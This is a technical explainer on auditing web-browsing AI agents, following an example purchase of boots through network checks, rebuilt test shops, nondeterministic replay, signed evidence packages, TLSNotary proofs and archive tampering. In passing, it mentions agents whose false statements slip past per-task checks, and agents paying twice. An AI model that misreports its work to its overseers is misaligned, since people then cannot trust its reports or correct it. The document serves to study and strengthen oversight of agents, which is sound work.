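{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "last_event_only": true,
  "expected": {
    "url": "https://shop.example/orders",
    "http_method": "POST",
    "headers": {"referer": "https://shop.example/checkout"},
    "post_data": {"sku": "WB-42", "qty": "1", "total": "79.00"},
    "response_status": 200,
    "event_type": "modification"
  }
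}
```

The referer header contains the address of the page that sent the request, so here it should be the checkout page. The table compares the check with two possible recordings.

| Field | Expected | Correct order | Order for the wrong size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | /orders | /orders | /orders |
| Method | POST | POST | POST |
| Product number | WB-42 | WB-42 | WB-41 |
| Quantity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
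| Total | 79.00 | 79.00 | 79.00 |
| Status | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Result | | Pass | Fail |

The check would still work if the shop later moved its buttons, because it doesn't use the page's layout. A benchmark designer can work out the expected request in advance by completing the task. An auditor has to infer it, taking the size from the user's instructions and the product number from the page the agent read.

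*Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) compared WebArena Verified with checks written separately for each task. In early experiments, the separate checks wrongly passed some runs because they missed formatting errors and false statements by the agent. Inspecting the full HAR file exposed these problems. The paper doesn't report how many runs wrongly passed, so it is unclear how much difference this made.

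The check above would pass a session that ordered the boots twice. By default, the program examines only the last matching request, and its other setting accepts the session if any request matches. For a purchase, the checker also has to count the orders. *EnvOS* (2026), which audits agents that operate computers, includes this among its five conditions:

| EnvOS condition | For the boots |
|---|---|
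| The target state is correct | The order is for size 42 at €79 |
| There is exactly one commit, the action that makes a change final | One order |
| Nothing else changed | No newsletter subscription or new default address |
| The workflow continued from the commit | The agent went on from this order without starting again |
| The final report is correct | The agent told the user what it had bought |

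During development, EnvOS's developers also tested their checking program on deliberately altered cases. It accepted both valid cases and rejected all nine corrupted ones. An operator could run a similar test by duplicating the order request in a copy of the capture and seeing whether the check reports two orders.

### When the order doesn't come from the page

A check that requires one particular browser request can fail an agent that did what the user wanted. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to call a website's functions, many of them through the site's API, the interface it provides for other software. On WebArena's forum, the agent could create the right post without submitting the form in the recorded browser. Its request might then differ in address, method or content from the one WebArena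 Verified checks for.

Chow and colleagues therefore checked their agent's answer or the resulting state of the website, such as whether the forum contained the post, instead of using the network check. For tasks that only asked the agent to open a page, they required a piece of information found only on that page. They gave browser agents credit if they passed either kind of check.

An agent can place an order through an API instead of the web page, which is a strong objection to using one expected request in a benchmark. This will matter more as agents write code instead of clicking. An auditor can also accept the equivalent API request, but this only works if the recording contains that request. If the agent's program sent the order from outside the recorded browser, the HAR file might not contain it, so a missing order would be weak evidence that the agent bought nothing. The operator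 should send traffic from the agent's code through the same recording proxy as the browser's.

Some logs also record requests without the full responses. *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that logs the addresses, methods and parameters of requests so that the organizers can verify its work, but doesn't store full response bodies. For the boots, such a log could show that the agent ordered one pair in size 42, but it might not show whether the shop replied with an order number or "Card declined".

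### What only the server's records can confirm

Even a complete recording contains only what the browser sent and what the server replied. A shop can return status 200 with a page that says the card was declined. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* lists page text among the things its check can't verify. Status 202 means only that the server has accepted a request for later processing. The shop might confirm the order and cancel it an hour later because its stock count was wrong.

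| Question | Evidence in the capture | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent order? | The request | The capture is usually enough |
| Did the shop acknowledge the order? | The response | The capture is usually enough |
| Did the shop create one order or two? | The number of requests and their keys | The shop's order table |
| Did the user pay? | At most, a message on the page | The bank's or payment company's records |
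| Why was the price €79? | Often nothing | The shop's price and discount records |
| Did a message arrive? | At most, "Message sent" | The recipient's mailbox |

An operator can collect some of this evidence during the session. After paying, the agent could open the user's order history, which is normally a safe GET request, and the operator could store the page. The stored page would show how many orders the shop listed a few seconds after the payment. The confirmation email and the card statement are also useful because they come from outside the browser session. For example, if the statement shows one charge of €79, the agent probably didn't pay twice. A later cancellation would appear only in a later email or in the shop's own records.

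### Rebuilding the website

To test how an agent behaves when its actions have consequences, an operator needs a rebuilt site, because stored requests and captured pages can't respond to a new purchase. The rebuilt site's database serves as *S* in the formula above. The operator can read it after each run and then restore the starting data.

*WebHarbor* contains 153 such sites. Of its 3,518 tasks, 1,253 (36%) make a lasting change to a site's data, and 448 are transactions or bookings. Resetting a site takes about six seconds, so a tester can run the same purchase hundreds of times from the same starting point.

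The WebHarbor team used the tasks to decide which pages, products and functions each site needed, because rebuilding all of a large shop would be impractical. A coding agent explores the real website in a browser and notes its appearance, page addresses and controls. It then builds an imitation with its own database and local copies of images, or similar substitutes. It attempts each task on the new site, fixes the first step that doesn't work, resets the site and starts again. It also adds plausible alternatives, such as products that almost meet the user's requirements, because the task would be too easy if the shop sold only one pair of boots.

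People then compare the result with the real site and carry out every task. A site goes through two or three rounds of review on average, each lasting one to two hours. That is two to six hours per site, or roughly 300 to 900 hours for all 153. The whole project took 57 contributors about five months.

A pilot study of 26 sites showed why this review was necessary. Of these, 13 had visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that didn't respond. The coding agents often missed these problems, but human reviewers found them easily. If a payment button did nothing, the agent couldn't buy the boots, and the test could record this as the agent's failure.

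Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on WebHarbor than on the live sites it imitates. The WebHarbor team attributes this to fewer outdated pages and access restrictions, but the copies could also be easier. The agents ranked in the same order in both tests, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. This is encouraging for comparing agents, but an operator shouldn't take a success rate on WebHarbor as a forecast for live sites.

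Even with access to the database, it can be hard to tell whether a run succeeded. When GPT-6 Astra used the sites through a graphical interface, WebHarbor's checking scripts passed 86.7% of its runs, while an AI judge passed 95.4%. The WebHarbor team acknowledges that both methods can miss valid alternative solutions or subtle failures.

To check the boots purchase, a script could compare the database before and after the run. A correct purchase should add one order for size 42 and reduce the stock of that product by one, with no unrelated changes to the user's account. This check covers EnvOS's first three conditions. It also answers Chow and colleagues' objection, because the order counts however the agent placed it.

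### How closely do rebuilt sites resemble the originals?

WebAnything, the automatic system mentioned earlier, rebuilds sites without people repairing each one. One AI model explores the original site and builds the copy, and another checks the copy against observations of the original. The system repairs any errors this check finds, and returns to the original site for more evidence if it has too little to judge. Xie and colleagues have built 244 sites this way. For the 84 sites with cost records, the recorded cost of model calls averaged $2.63 per site, but the true cost is higher because some calls had no recorded price.

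They compared both systems' copies with stored records of how the original pages looked, using 14 page states from five sites that both systems had rebuilt.

| Measure (1 is a perfect match) | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of pixels | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Similarity of visual structure | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Overlap of text | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Three people also compared the copies without knowing which system had made them. They agreed that WebAnything's copy was closer to the original in 12 cases and that the other two cases were ties.

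The text scores are the most relevant to the boots dispute because the price is text. A score of 0.26 means most of the wording differed, but the comparison was not entirely even because some of the stored original pages had display errors, and the conditions for running scripts differed between the originals and the copies when Xie and colleagues measured the text. Even a score of 0.85 would not establish the price, since a page can match almost perfectly and still show €95 where the original showed €79.

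WebHarbor's copies passed 76.7% of all the interaction tests, which checked what the sites could do. WebAnything's copies looked more like the originals but passed 63.3%. For testing purchases, the interaction score probably matters more than visual similarity, as long as the agent can read the products and prices.

Xie and colleagues' records also show why a builder's own tests are insufficient. In 229 pairs of reports, the builder and the independent checker had each examined a site. The builder's checks passed in 219 of them, but the independent checker found well-supported discrepancies in 39.

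### Why a rebuilt shop can't settle the dispute

Neither project can see the original website's server program or database, so the builders have to infer its rules from what the browser shows. Several rules can fit the same observations. Suppose the capture shows only that this user, a returning customer, saw the boots at €79:

| Possible rule at the real shop | Price for this user | Price for a new customer |
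|---|---|---|
| The boots cost €79 for everyone | €79 | €79 |
| They cost €85, with €6 off for returning customers | €79 | €85 |
| They cost €79 for half of all visitors in an experiment | €79 | €79 or €85 |

All three rules reproduce the page the agent saw, so whoever rebuilds the shop has to choose one, and the copy will follow that choice. If the builder enters €79 for everyone, a new customer on the rebuilt site will see €79, but this isn't evidence about the real shop's prices. Recording more visits could eliminate some rules, but not those that applied only on a day or to an account nobody recorded. *WebHarbor* says that it "imitates target website rather than equaling it".

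A rebuilt shop is much more useful for questions about the agent. Suppose the user received two pairs of boots and the operator suspects that the agent clicked "Pay" twice. The operator could make the rebuilt shop wait 30 seconds before replying to the order, then count the orders in its database. If 10 out of 50 runs produced two orders, that would show that the agent tends to click again when the shop is slow, and the operator should fix that. It would also make the suspicion more plausible, but the real shop might have recognized a repeated idempotency key and created only one order from the agent's clicks. Somebody would have to check the real shop's order table to find out.

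## Can the agent itself be run again on the recorded pages?

In the double-payment test, every run would start from the same rebuilt shop with the same delay, but only some runs might end with two orders. If the shop is identical each time, the difference must come from the agent. Likewise, even if a replay proxy returns every page exactly as the agent first saw it, the agent may click on something else.

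### Why identical pages can lead to different clicks

A language model writes one token at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

*T* is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice more varied. The software then usually draws a token at random with these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

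| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Looking up the order is always the most likely choice, but at temperature 1 the agent does something else more than a third of the time. In the boots session, one token could determine whether the agent clicks ref_14 or ref_15. A different click would lead to a different page and change everything the agent decides from it.

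Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a hosted model repeatable. The software then normally picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling at random, but the scores themselves can vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor (GPU) gave identical results. But a provider processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one the model picks. In one test, 1,000 identical requests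 at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. When Thinking Machines made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 matched, but the model ran more slowly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* still described the same problem in November 2026. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect the output, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a provider is likely to send successive requests to different GPUs.

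A week after the purchase, the provider may also be running a different model under the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update models, safety policies and servers without changing the address customers use. A model name in the log is therefore weak evidence of which version made the decision. If the provider withdraws the model, an operator without its own copy can't run it again.

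An ambiguous request can add to the variation between runs. If a user asks for "the cheapest walking boots", the agent might include delivery costs in one run and leave them out in the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies ambiguous instructions separately from random variation and from changes in the agent's plan.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Repeated runs can differ a lot. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times. A Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

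*Repair or Resample?* repeated 54 successful runs of web tasks three times each at temperature zero. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed. Some of the tasks used live websites, so changed pages may explain some of the failures.

The result also depends on what the checker compares. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined three runs for each of 50 data-handling cases. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a faulty record, but only one also called the tool to escalate it to a person. For the boots, twenty runs could all buy the €79 pair even if some never sorted by price. Comparing only tool names would hide other differences, since choosing size 41 and choosing size 42 are both a "left_click".

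An operator should also report the number of runs. Khatchadourian calculates that if an agent makes one choice with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only about 43% of the time.

### Serving the recorded responses back

The standard remedy is to record every response from the model and its tools, and return the recorded response when the agent's program makes the same request again. This reruns the program without rerunning the model.

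Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system that works this way. It computes a hash of each complete model request and stores the response under it:

key = hash(system message, user messages, model name, tool definitions, output format).

For a tool, the key consists of the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. In ActiveGraph's permissive replay mode, a request with no matching key goes to the live model, and the new response becomes part of a new run. In strict mode, the system compares the new events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. For example, if part of the program reads the current time directly, the replay passes in permissive mode but fails in strict mode.

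In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three invented companies, using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced byte-identical logs of 671 events. This shows that the bookkeeping works, but every response came from stored examples, so the demonstration doesn't measure how well the system handles websites.

These keys would work poorly for a browser agent. Its "read_page" call may have the same arguments on every page, so the tool key alone couldn't distinguish the basket before the agent added the boots from the basket afterwards. The model's key is a hash of a request that contains the page listing, so a single new advertisement changes the key and the recorded decision no longer matches.

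Other systems also use the position of a call, which helps with the repeated "read_page" calls.

| System | How it finds the recorded response | What happens when the calls differ |
|---|---|---|
| ActiveGraph | Hash of the request | A new call in permissive mode, an error in strict mode |
| Chronicle | Name of the call and its number, such as the third model call | An error if the number of calls changes |
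| The recorder in *Repair or Resample?* | Position and content of the request | The replay stops at the first mismatch |

The last rule is the safest for an audit because it checks both what the agent asked and when.

### Running only part of the session live

A replay that returns every recorded response can't show whether a repair would have prevented a mistake. Suppose the agent ordered the wrong size, and the operator has since added a check that compares the order with the user's request. If the replay returns the old order confirmation, the new check never runs.

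*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this with cut-point replay. The tool records the input and output of each model call, each tool call and each choice of which part of the program runs next. The operator then chooses which of these steps return their recorded outputs and which run live with new code. For the boots, the recorded model response would order size 41 again, and the new check would run on that order. The payment function would also run live, so it should connect to a test shop.

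They tried this on six small recorded failures, including a refund for the wrong amount, an email to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In another, a trading agent read a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock instead of $1,000. In all six, the faulty code failed the cut-point test, while the repaired code and a version with a harmless edit passed. All three versions failed a comparison test that returned recorded outputs at every boundary, because the test never ran the code that had changed.

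Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥". Cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and the comparison test detected none. Another 110 did not change what happened with the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. The remaining 31 changed only details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. The cut-point tests caught 51 of the 82 alterations that had any effect (62%), and none of those they missed let the recorded unsafe action through. However, a recording tests only one input, so a check that stops the order for size 41 might still miss an order for two pairs.

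Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per boundary, which is 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call, and used at most 1.44 kilobytes. A browser agent's screenshots would need far more space, but the delay would probably still be negligible.

The main limitation is that all six failures used fixed code in place of the model. The replays were identical in 20 repetitions, but this doesn't show how reliably the tool would record and reproduce an agent that uses a real model. The failures also had only three steps each, with no loops or retries.

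*Repair or Resample?* used a real model, and its results suggest that replaying a recorded beginning makes the same failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It re-ran 536 failed web tasks three times from the start, and three times with recorded responses up to the point of failure. The same failure returned in 68% of the full re-runs and 81% of those with a recorded beginning. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the beginning contained two or three events, and 26 points when it contained at least nine. In one case, three attempts with identical beginnings gave three different answers. In another, Wikipedia responded normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

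### Which decision led to the wrong boots?

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) allows for the possibility that a model may not repeat itself by reporting an action-match rate, the share of replayed actions that match the recorded ones. If 11 of the 12 actions in the boots session match, the rate is 92%. The operator still has to check the mismatch, which could be a harmless scroll or the choice of boots. A local model repeated its actions exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, which keeps the random draws the same on each run.

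Shah also uses the variation to find out which step caused a failure. The method keeps the recorded actions before a chosen step, lets the model decide that step again, and continues from there many times. Suppose the agent ordered size 41 because it chose the wrong filter at step 3:

| The model decides again from | New runs that order size 41 |
|---|---|
| Step 2, the search | 4 of 20 |
| Step 3, the size filter | 4 of 20 |
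| Step 4, sorting by price | 20 of 20 |

Restarting at step 2 seems to help as much as restarting at step 3, but only because the model also gets to redo step 3. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still changes the result by more than chance would explain, in this case the size filter.

The method found the right step in artificial examples where Shah knew the cause in advance. The tools were also simulated, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a real website, where it would need captured pages for every filter the model might choose.

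### What does each replay mode guarantee?

NovaFabric, the recorder for agent runs, has five replay modes in its October 2026 version. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists what each one does:

| Mode | Does the agent's program run again? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | No | A read-only view of the record |
| Semantic | No | A score for how similar the recorded responses' wording is |
| Exact | No | A report on whether the record meets the conditions for an exact re-run |
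| Mocked | Yes | A run that uses the recorded model and tool responses |
| Intervention | Yes | A run in which the operator has replaced some responses |

The name "exact" can mislead because its meaning has changed. In the September version, an exact replay meant running the same model again in the same environment, but an exact replay now runs nothing. An operator who reports an "exact replay" should therefore state the version.

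Mocked mode comes closest to repeating the boots session. By default, it stops with an error if the program makes a call with no recorded response or finishes without using every recorded response. A replay needs the tools' recorded responses as much as the model's. In the September evaluation, none of the ten replays called a live model, but only two finished. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that the recorder was returning the model's responses but not the tools', so the programs tried to contact the original machines and timed out.

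The October version also returns recorded results from tools that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, and from Python functions that the developer has marked. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation with these changes. The recorder reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so an operator should still disconnect the machine from the internet.

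### What should a browser agent record?

An operator can replay a browser agent's session from recorded page listings and screenshots or from recorded network traffic. With the listings and screenshots, the model receives exactly what it received the first time and no browser is needed, but the recording can't show the result of a different click. With the network traffic, a replay proxy sends the recorded responses to a browser, which can handle some new clicks, but the page may differ slightly from the original. It makes sense to record both, along with the other inputs that could change the agent's decisions.

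| Boundary | What to record | Possible problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The full request and response, the model's name and its settings | A new decision replaces the original one |
| Browser tools | Each call with its arguments and result | The model receives a slightly different page |
| Network | Requests and responses | The browser can't load the page |
| Clock | The times read by the agent's program and by the page | A new date in the instructions changes the model request |
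| User input | Messages and approvals, and when they arrived | The agent waits for an approval or continues without one |

Suppose the operator runs the model again and it clicks size 41 where the original agent clicked 42. A replay that returns the next recorded result without checking the click would show the list for size 42. The model might then treat the filter as broken, or buy the right boots despite having chosen the wrong size. The replay program should compare the click with the record and, if they differ, either stop or continue in a browser running on the captured pages.

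That browser must have carried out the earlier actions itself. If the model has only received a recorded message that the boots are in the basket, the browser's own basket is still empty. After the handover, the new click may also need a page missing from the capture. If so, the run ends without an answer.

### Reproducing one run or sampling new ones

If the operator replays the boots session twenty times with all the recorded responses, including the model's, the agent should buy the same boots each time. Every run reuses the model's original decision, so the replays can show that the agent's program handles those responses consistently, but they aren't evidence that the model would decide the same way again.

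Running the model afresh twenty times on the recorded pages shows how often it makes the same choice. If 14 of the 20 runs buy the same €79 boots, the best estimate of that rate is 70%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions that Shah also uses, is about 48% to 85%. The estimate applies only to this model version, these instructions and these captured pages.

The original log and capture, not the 14 new runs, show what happened the first time. If they record an order for the €79 pair, the agent ordered that pair, even if it didn't in any of the new runs. The agent could also have overlooked the same cheaper pair in all 14.

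The operator also has to decide how to count runs that leave the capture. Suppose four of the other six runs ended because a page was missing. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 14/16, or 88%. But any number of those four might have bought the same boots on the live site, so the share among these 20 could be from 70% to 90%, even before allowing for chance. It is better to report the four runs separately.

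New runs can also miss a rare mistake. If the agent pays twice in 2% of its purchases, the chance that 20 runs include no double payment is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. So if a user's card statement shows two charges, 20 clean re-runs are weak evidence that the agent didn't pay twice.

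## Why should anyone trust the recording, and how can a person check it?

Suppose a replay of the boots session works perfectly and shows no cheaper pair in size 42. The user might still reject it, because the company that ran the agent also made the capture. Anyone who can write a WARC file can delete a €69 pair from the product list, and the company has a motive to do so, since an accurate list might require it to pay a refund.

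An operator can make later changes detectable quite cheaply, but it is much harder to prove that the shop really sent the list.

### What do a hash, a signature and a timestamp establish?

The WACZ package format has an optional signing extension. Kreymer, Cushman and Summers, in *WACZ Signing and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. The file `datapackage.json` lists a hash for every file in the package.
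2. A second file, `datapackage-digest.json`, contains a hash of that list.
3. The operator signs this hash with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create it.
4. An outside timestamp server signs the operator's signature together with the current time.

In symbols, if *H* is the hash function,

*h* = *H*(datapackage.json), *s* = Sign(operator's key, *h*), τ = Sign(timestamp server's key, *s* and the time).

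If someone deletes the €69 pair after signing, the WARC file no longer matches its hash in the list. Correcting the list changes *h*, so the signature fails. The operator has the key and could re-sign the altered package, but would then need a new timestamp. If the timestamp is from 10:20 on 27 November, the operator finished the package a week before the user complained.

| Check | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
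|---|---|---|
| Hash | The files match the list | Somebody may have replaced both the files and the list |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the list | The key may not be the operator's, or the operator may have signed false data |
| Timestamp | The signature existed by that time | The data may have been false from the start |

The signature can be anonymous or tied to a web domain. An anonymous signature comes with a public key, and the checker must learn from another source who owns the key. A domain signature uses the key of a certificate for a website, such as the operator's. Only the domain format has a field for the timestamp, so it suits an audit better.

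The verification procedure requires the package's stated creation date to be within ten minutes of the timestamp, but it does not compare the timestamp with the dates of the WARC records. A checker should make that comparison too, because if the last record is from 27 November and the timestamp is from 4 December, the operator had a week to alter the capture.

After the operator's certificate expires, a checker can also use a timestamp to establish that the certificate was valid when the operator signed, according to a standards document from the RFC Editor.

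A program can report that all these checks pass even if the operator issued their own timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that anyone can create a timestamp certificate and sign any time with it. NovaFabric therefore reports separately whether a timestamp is intact and whether it comes from an authority the checker trusts. The signing key has the same problem, because NovaFabric's evidence packages include the public key. Unless the checker already knows which key to expect, a successful check shows only that the package is consistent.

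The operator could also sign two captures on the same day, one with the €69 pair and one without, and later show whichever one suits it. NovaFabric can add each signed run to a log whose overall hash changes with every entry, so removing a run later is harder. But an operator that keeps the only copy could replace the whole log.

A simple remedy is for the operator to send the user the package's hash with the order confirmation. A SHA-256 hash is only 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to create a different package with the same hash. Sending the hash would commit the operator to one version before it knew whether the user would complain. A redacted copy would have a different hash, so the operator should sign it separately.

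The operator can still alter the list before signing it. Kreymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires trusting whoever made the archive.

### Why doesn't HTTPS prove what the shop sent?

The shop's server does prove its identity to the browser at the start of an HTTPS connection. The two then agree on secret keys, and the server attaches a tag to everything it sends:

tag = MAC(*k*, data),

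where MAC is a function that computes a short code from the data and a shared key *k*. The browser computes the tag again, and if the two match, it knows that nobody changed the product list on the way.

But the browser has *k* too. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a user could therefore change the data and compute a new, valid tag. The browser can rely on the tag because it did not write the response itself, but the tag can't prove to anyone else where the response came from. Saving the encrypted traffic and the keys doesn't help, because the operator could have produced both.

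Websites could sign their pages, and Kreymer and colleagues mention a proposal for doing so called signed exchanges, which would work only for shops that adopted it. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, brings another party into the connection to try to provide proof without the shop's cooperation.

In its original mode, the agent's machine and a verifier jointly carry out the browser's side of the encryption using multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result without revealing their secrets to each other. Neither has the full keys, so the operator can't compute a valid tag for a false list. The operator can later reveal the product list while keeping the session cookie hidden. If the person who will check the list can't take part during the purchase, a notary can take their place and sign a statement for later use.

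TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative. The verifier relays the encrypted traffic between the agent's machine and the shop, and keeps a copy that it can't read. The operator has the keys but can't alter that copy. The operator then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the traffic belongs to a genuine connection and contains the revealed text, without disclosing anything else.

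TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the time taken to prove a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response. Each time is the average of ten runs of the software outside a browser.

| | Multi-party mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable connection | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 5G mobile connection | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre connection | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Who connects to the shop | The agent's machine | The verifier |
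| Assumption about the network | None | Nobody intercepts the verifier's connection to the shop |

Multi-party mode is slow mainly because the agent's machine has to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection begins. At 5 megabits per second, that takes about 52 seconds.

Proving whole pages this way would be very expensive. According to HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), the median mobile home page was 2,164 kilobytes, more than a thousand times the test response. TLSNotary's FAQ estimates the upload in multi-party mode at 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent and 0.04 megabytes for each kilobyte received. If such a page took 50 requests of 1 kilobyte each, all in one session, the upload would be roughly

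25 + 50 × 10 + 2,164 × 0.04 ≈ 612 megabytes.

The operator could instead prove only the response that matters, the boots list, which is well under a kilobyte. A longer list need not take longer to prove if the operator reveals all of it. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), proxy mode took about 1.6 seconds for fully revealed responses of between 1 and 51 kilobytes. Hiding a single byte of the 51-kilobyte response raised the time to about 4.6 seconds. A list that also contains the user's name might therefore take longer to prove if the operator hides the name.

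Using TLSNotary with a browser agent has several practical difficulties. Its browser extension uses its own encryption software, so the proof might have to come from a second request, made just after the agent's original one. If both returned the same list, that would be good evidence but not proof of what the first contained. In proxy mode, the shop sees the verifier's network address and might block it or show a price for a different location. The protocol also supports only version 1.2 of TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses, so it doesn't work with shops that accept only version 1.3. TLSNotary was still being prepared for production use in 2026, and PSE, which lists it among its projects, planned the 1.0 release for the second half of the year.

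The verifier must also be independent of the operator. According to TLSNotary, a third-party verifier who colludes with the operator could vouch for an invented session in either mode. If the operator ran the notary itself, the user would have no more reason to believe the list than before.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies proofs of this kind to agents' execution traces. The server can be a website or a remote API, so an operator could presumably also prove what the model's provider returned. This would make it harder to fake the model's decisions.

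For public pages, TLSNotary itself recommends the less demanding method of letting an independent party intercept the traffic. That party could run an ordinary recording proxy, but it could then read the user's cookies and passwords. This makes it a poor choice for a logged-in purchase unless the user trusts that party with them.

### Can somebody change an archived page?

The operator doesn't control a public archive, so a copy of the boots page there may seem more trustworthy, but the shop may be able to influence what the archive shows. The University of Washington Security Lab's *Rewriting History* (2017) describes a demonstration in which a 2011 copy of a website temporarily displayed content from 2017.

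Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives using websites they had built. In seven, a publisher could change how its page appeared after the archive had saved it, because the archive could be made to run the page's scripts, which could load newer content when somebody opened the copy. The exception was Archive.Today, which removes the scripts and keeps only the finished page. But a publisher could get any of the eight to save or display something different from what ordinary visitors saw.

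Kirchner and colleagues reported these weaknesses to the archives in April 2025. Seven replied, and Perma.cc has released several fixes, so some of the weaknesses may be gone. Still, a shop could in principle show an archive a price of €79 while showing customers €85. Copies in several archives would not rule this out, because the shop could show all of them the same false price. An archive can also be wrong without any tampering. Weigle and colleagues found archived CNN homepages that contained stories from other months.

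The agent's own capture is less exposed to such changes if the operator replays it offline.

Checking the archive's stored files would not reveal this kind of change, because the files stay the same and only the displayed page differs. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) found in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that hashing the displayed page produces far too many false alarms to solve the problem. They opened 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over about 14 months, and each time computed a hash of the whole page, including its images and stylesheets. Although they tried to exclude changes that archives make on purpose, such as added banners, 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time.

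Many of the reasons the hashes changed were harmless. One US government page picked its header image at random from three. In another case, the Internet Archive filled in a missing image from the live site, so the page was more complete the next day. Temporary server errors and new replay software also changed the hashes.

An operator should therefore hash the stored files and treat a change in the displayed page as a reason to investigate. It could also publish the hashes. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposed publishing hashes of archived pages and saving them in several independent archives, so that someone could later check a page without relying on the archive that holds it. The later results suggest that this check would often fail for displayed pages, but it should work for a finished WACZ file, because the file doesn't change.

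### What do courts and record-keeping rules ask for?

Lawyers already use web archives, for instance to show when somebody first described an invention in public. US courts have generally wanted a witness who can explain how the archive made its copy. In United States v. Gasperini (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the use of Wayback Machine pages as evidence after an Internet Archive employee testified about how the Wayback Machine worked. In Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring (2022), another appeals court held that a trial judge should not have accepted an archived page as beyond dispute without such testimony.

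Hashes can sometimes replace part of the testimony. Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches the original, typically because their hashes are identical. The opposing party can still argue that the original was false. A court might accept that a WACZ file is the one the operator made on 27 November but doubt that it contains everything the shop sent.

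NovaFabric labels each evidence package as self-authenticating, as needing further foundation (such as a witness), or as incomplete. The label may help an operator notice what is missing, but only a court can decide whether to admit the package.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't require captures of the web pages a system used, or the ability to replay a session. Other articles generally require the companies that provide or use such a system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

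These duties depend on what the system is for. An agent that buys boots is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants may well be. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so an operator should check which date is now in force. A recruitment agent's log might satisfy Article 12 without showing what an applicant's web page contained when the agent rejected the applicant.

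### How can a person check a long session?

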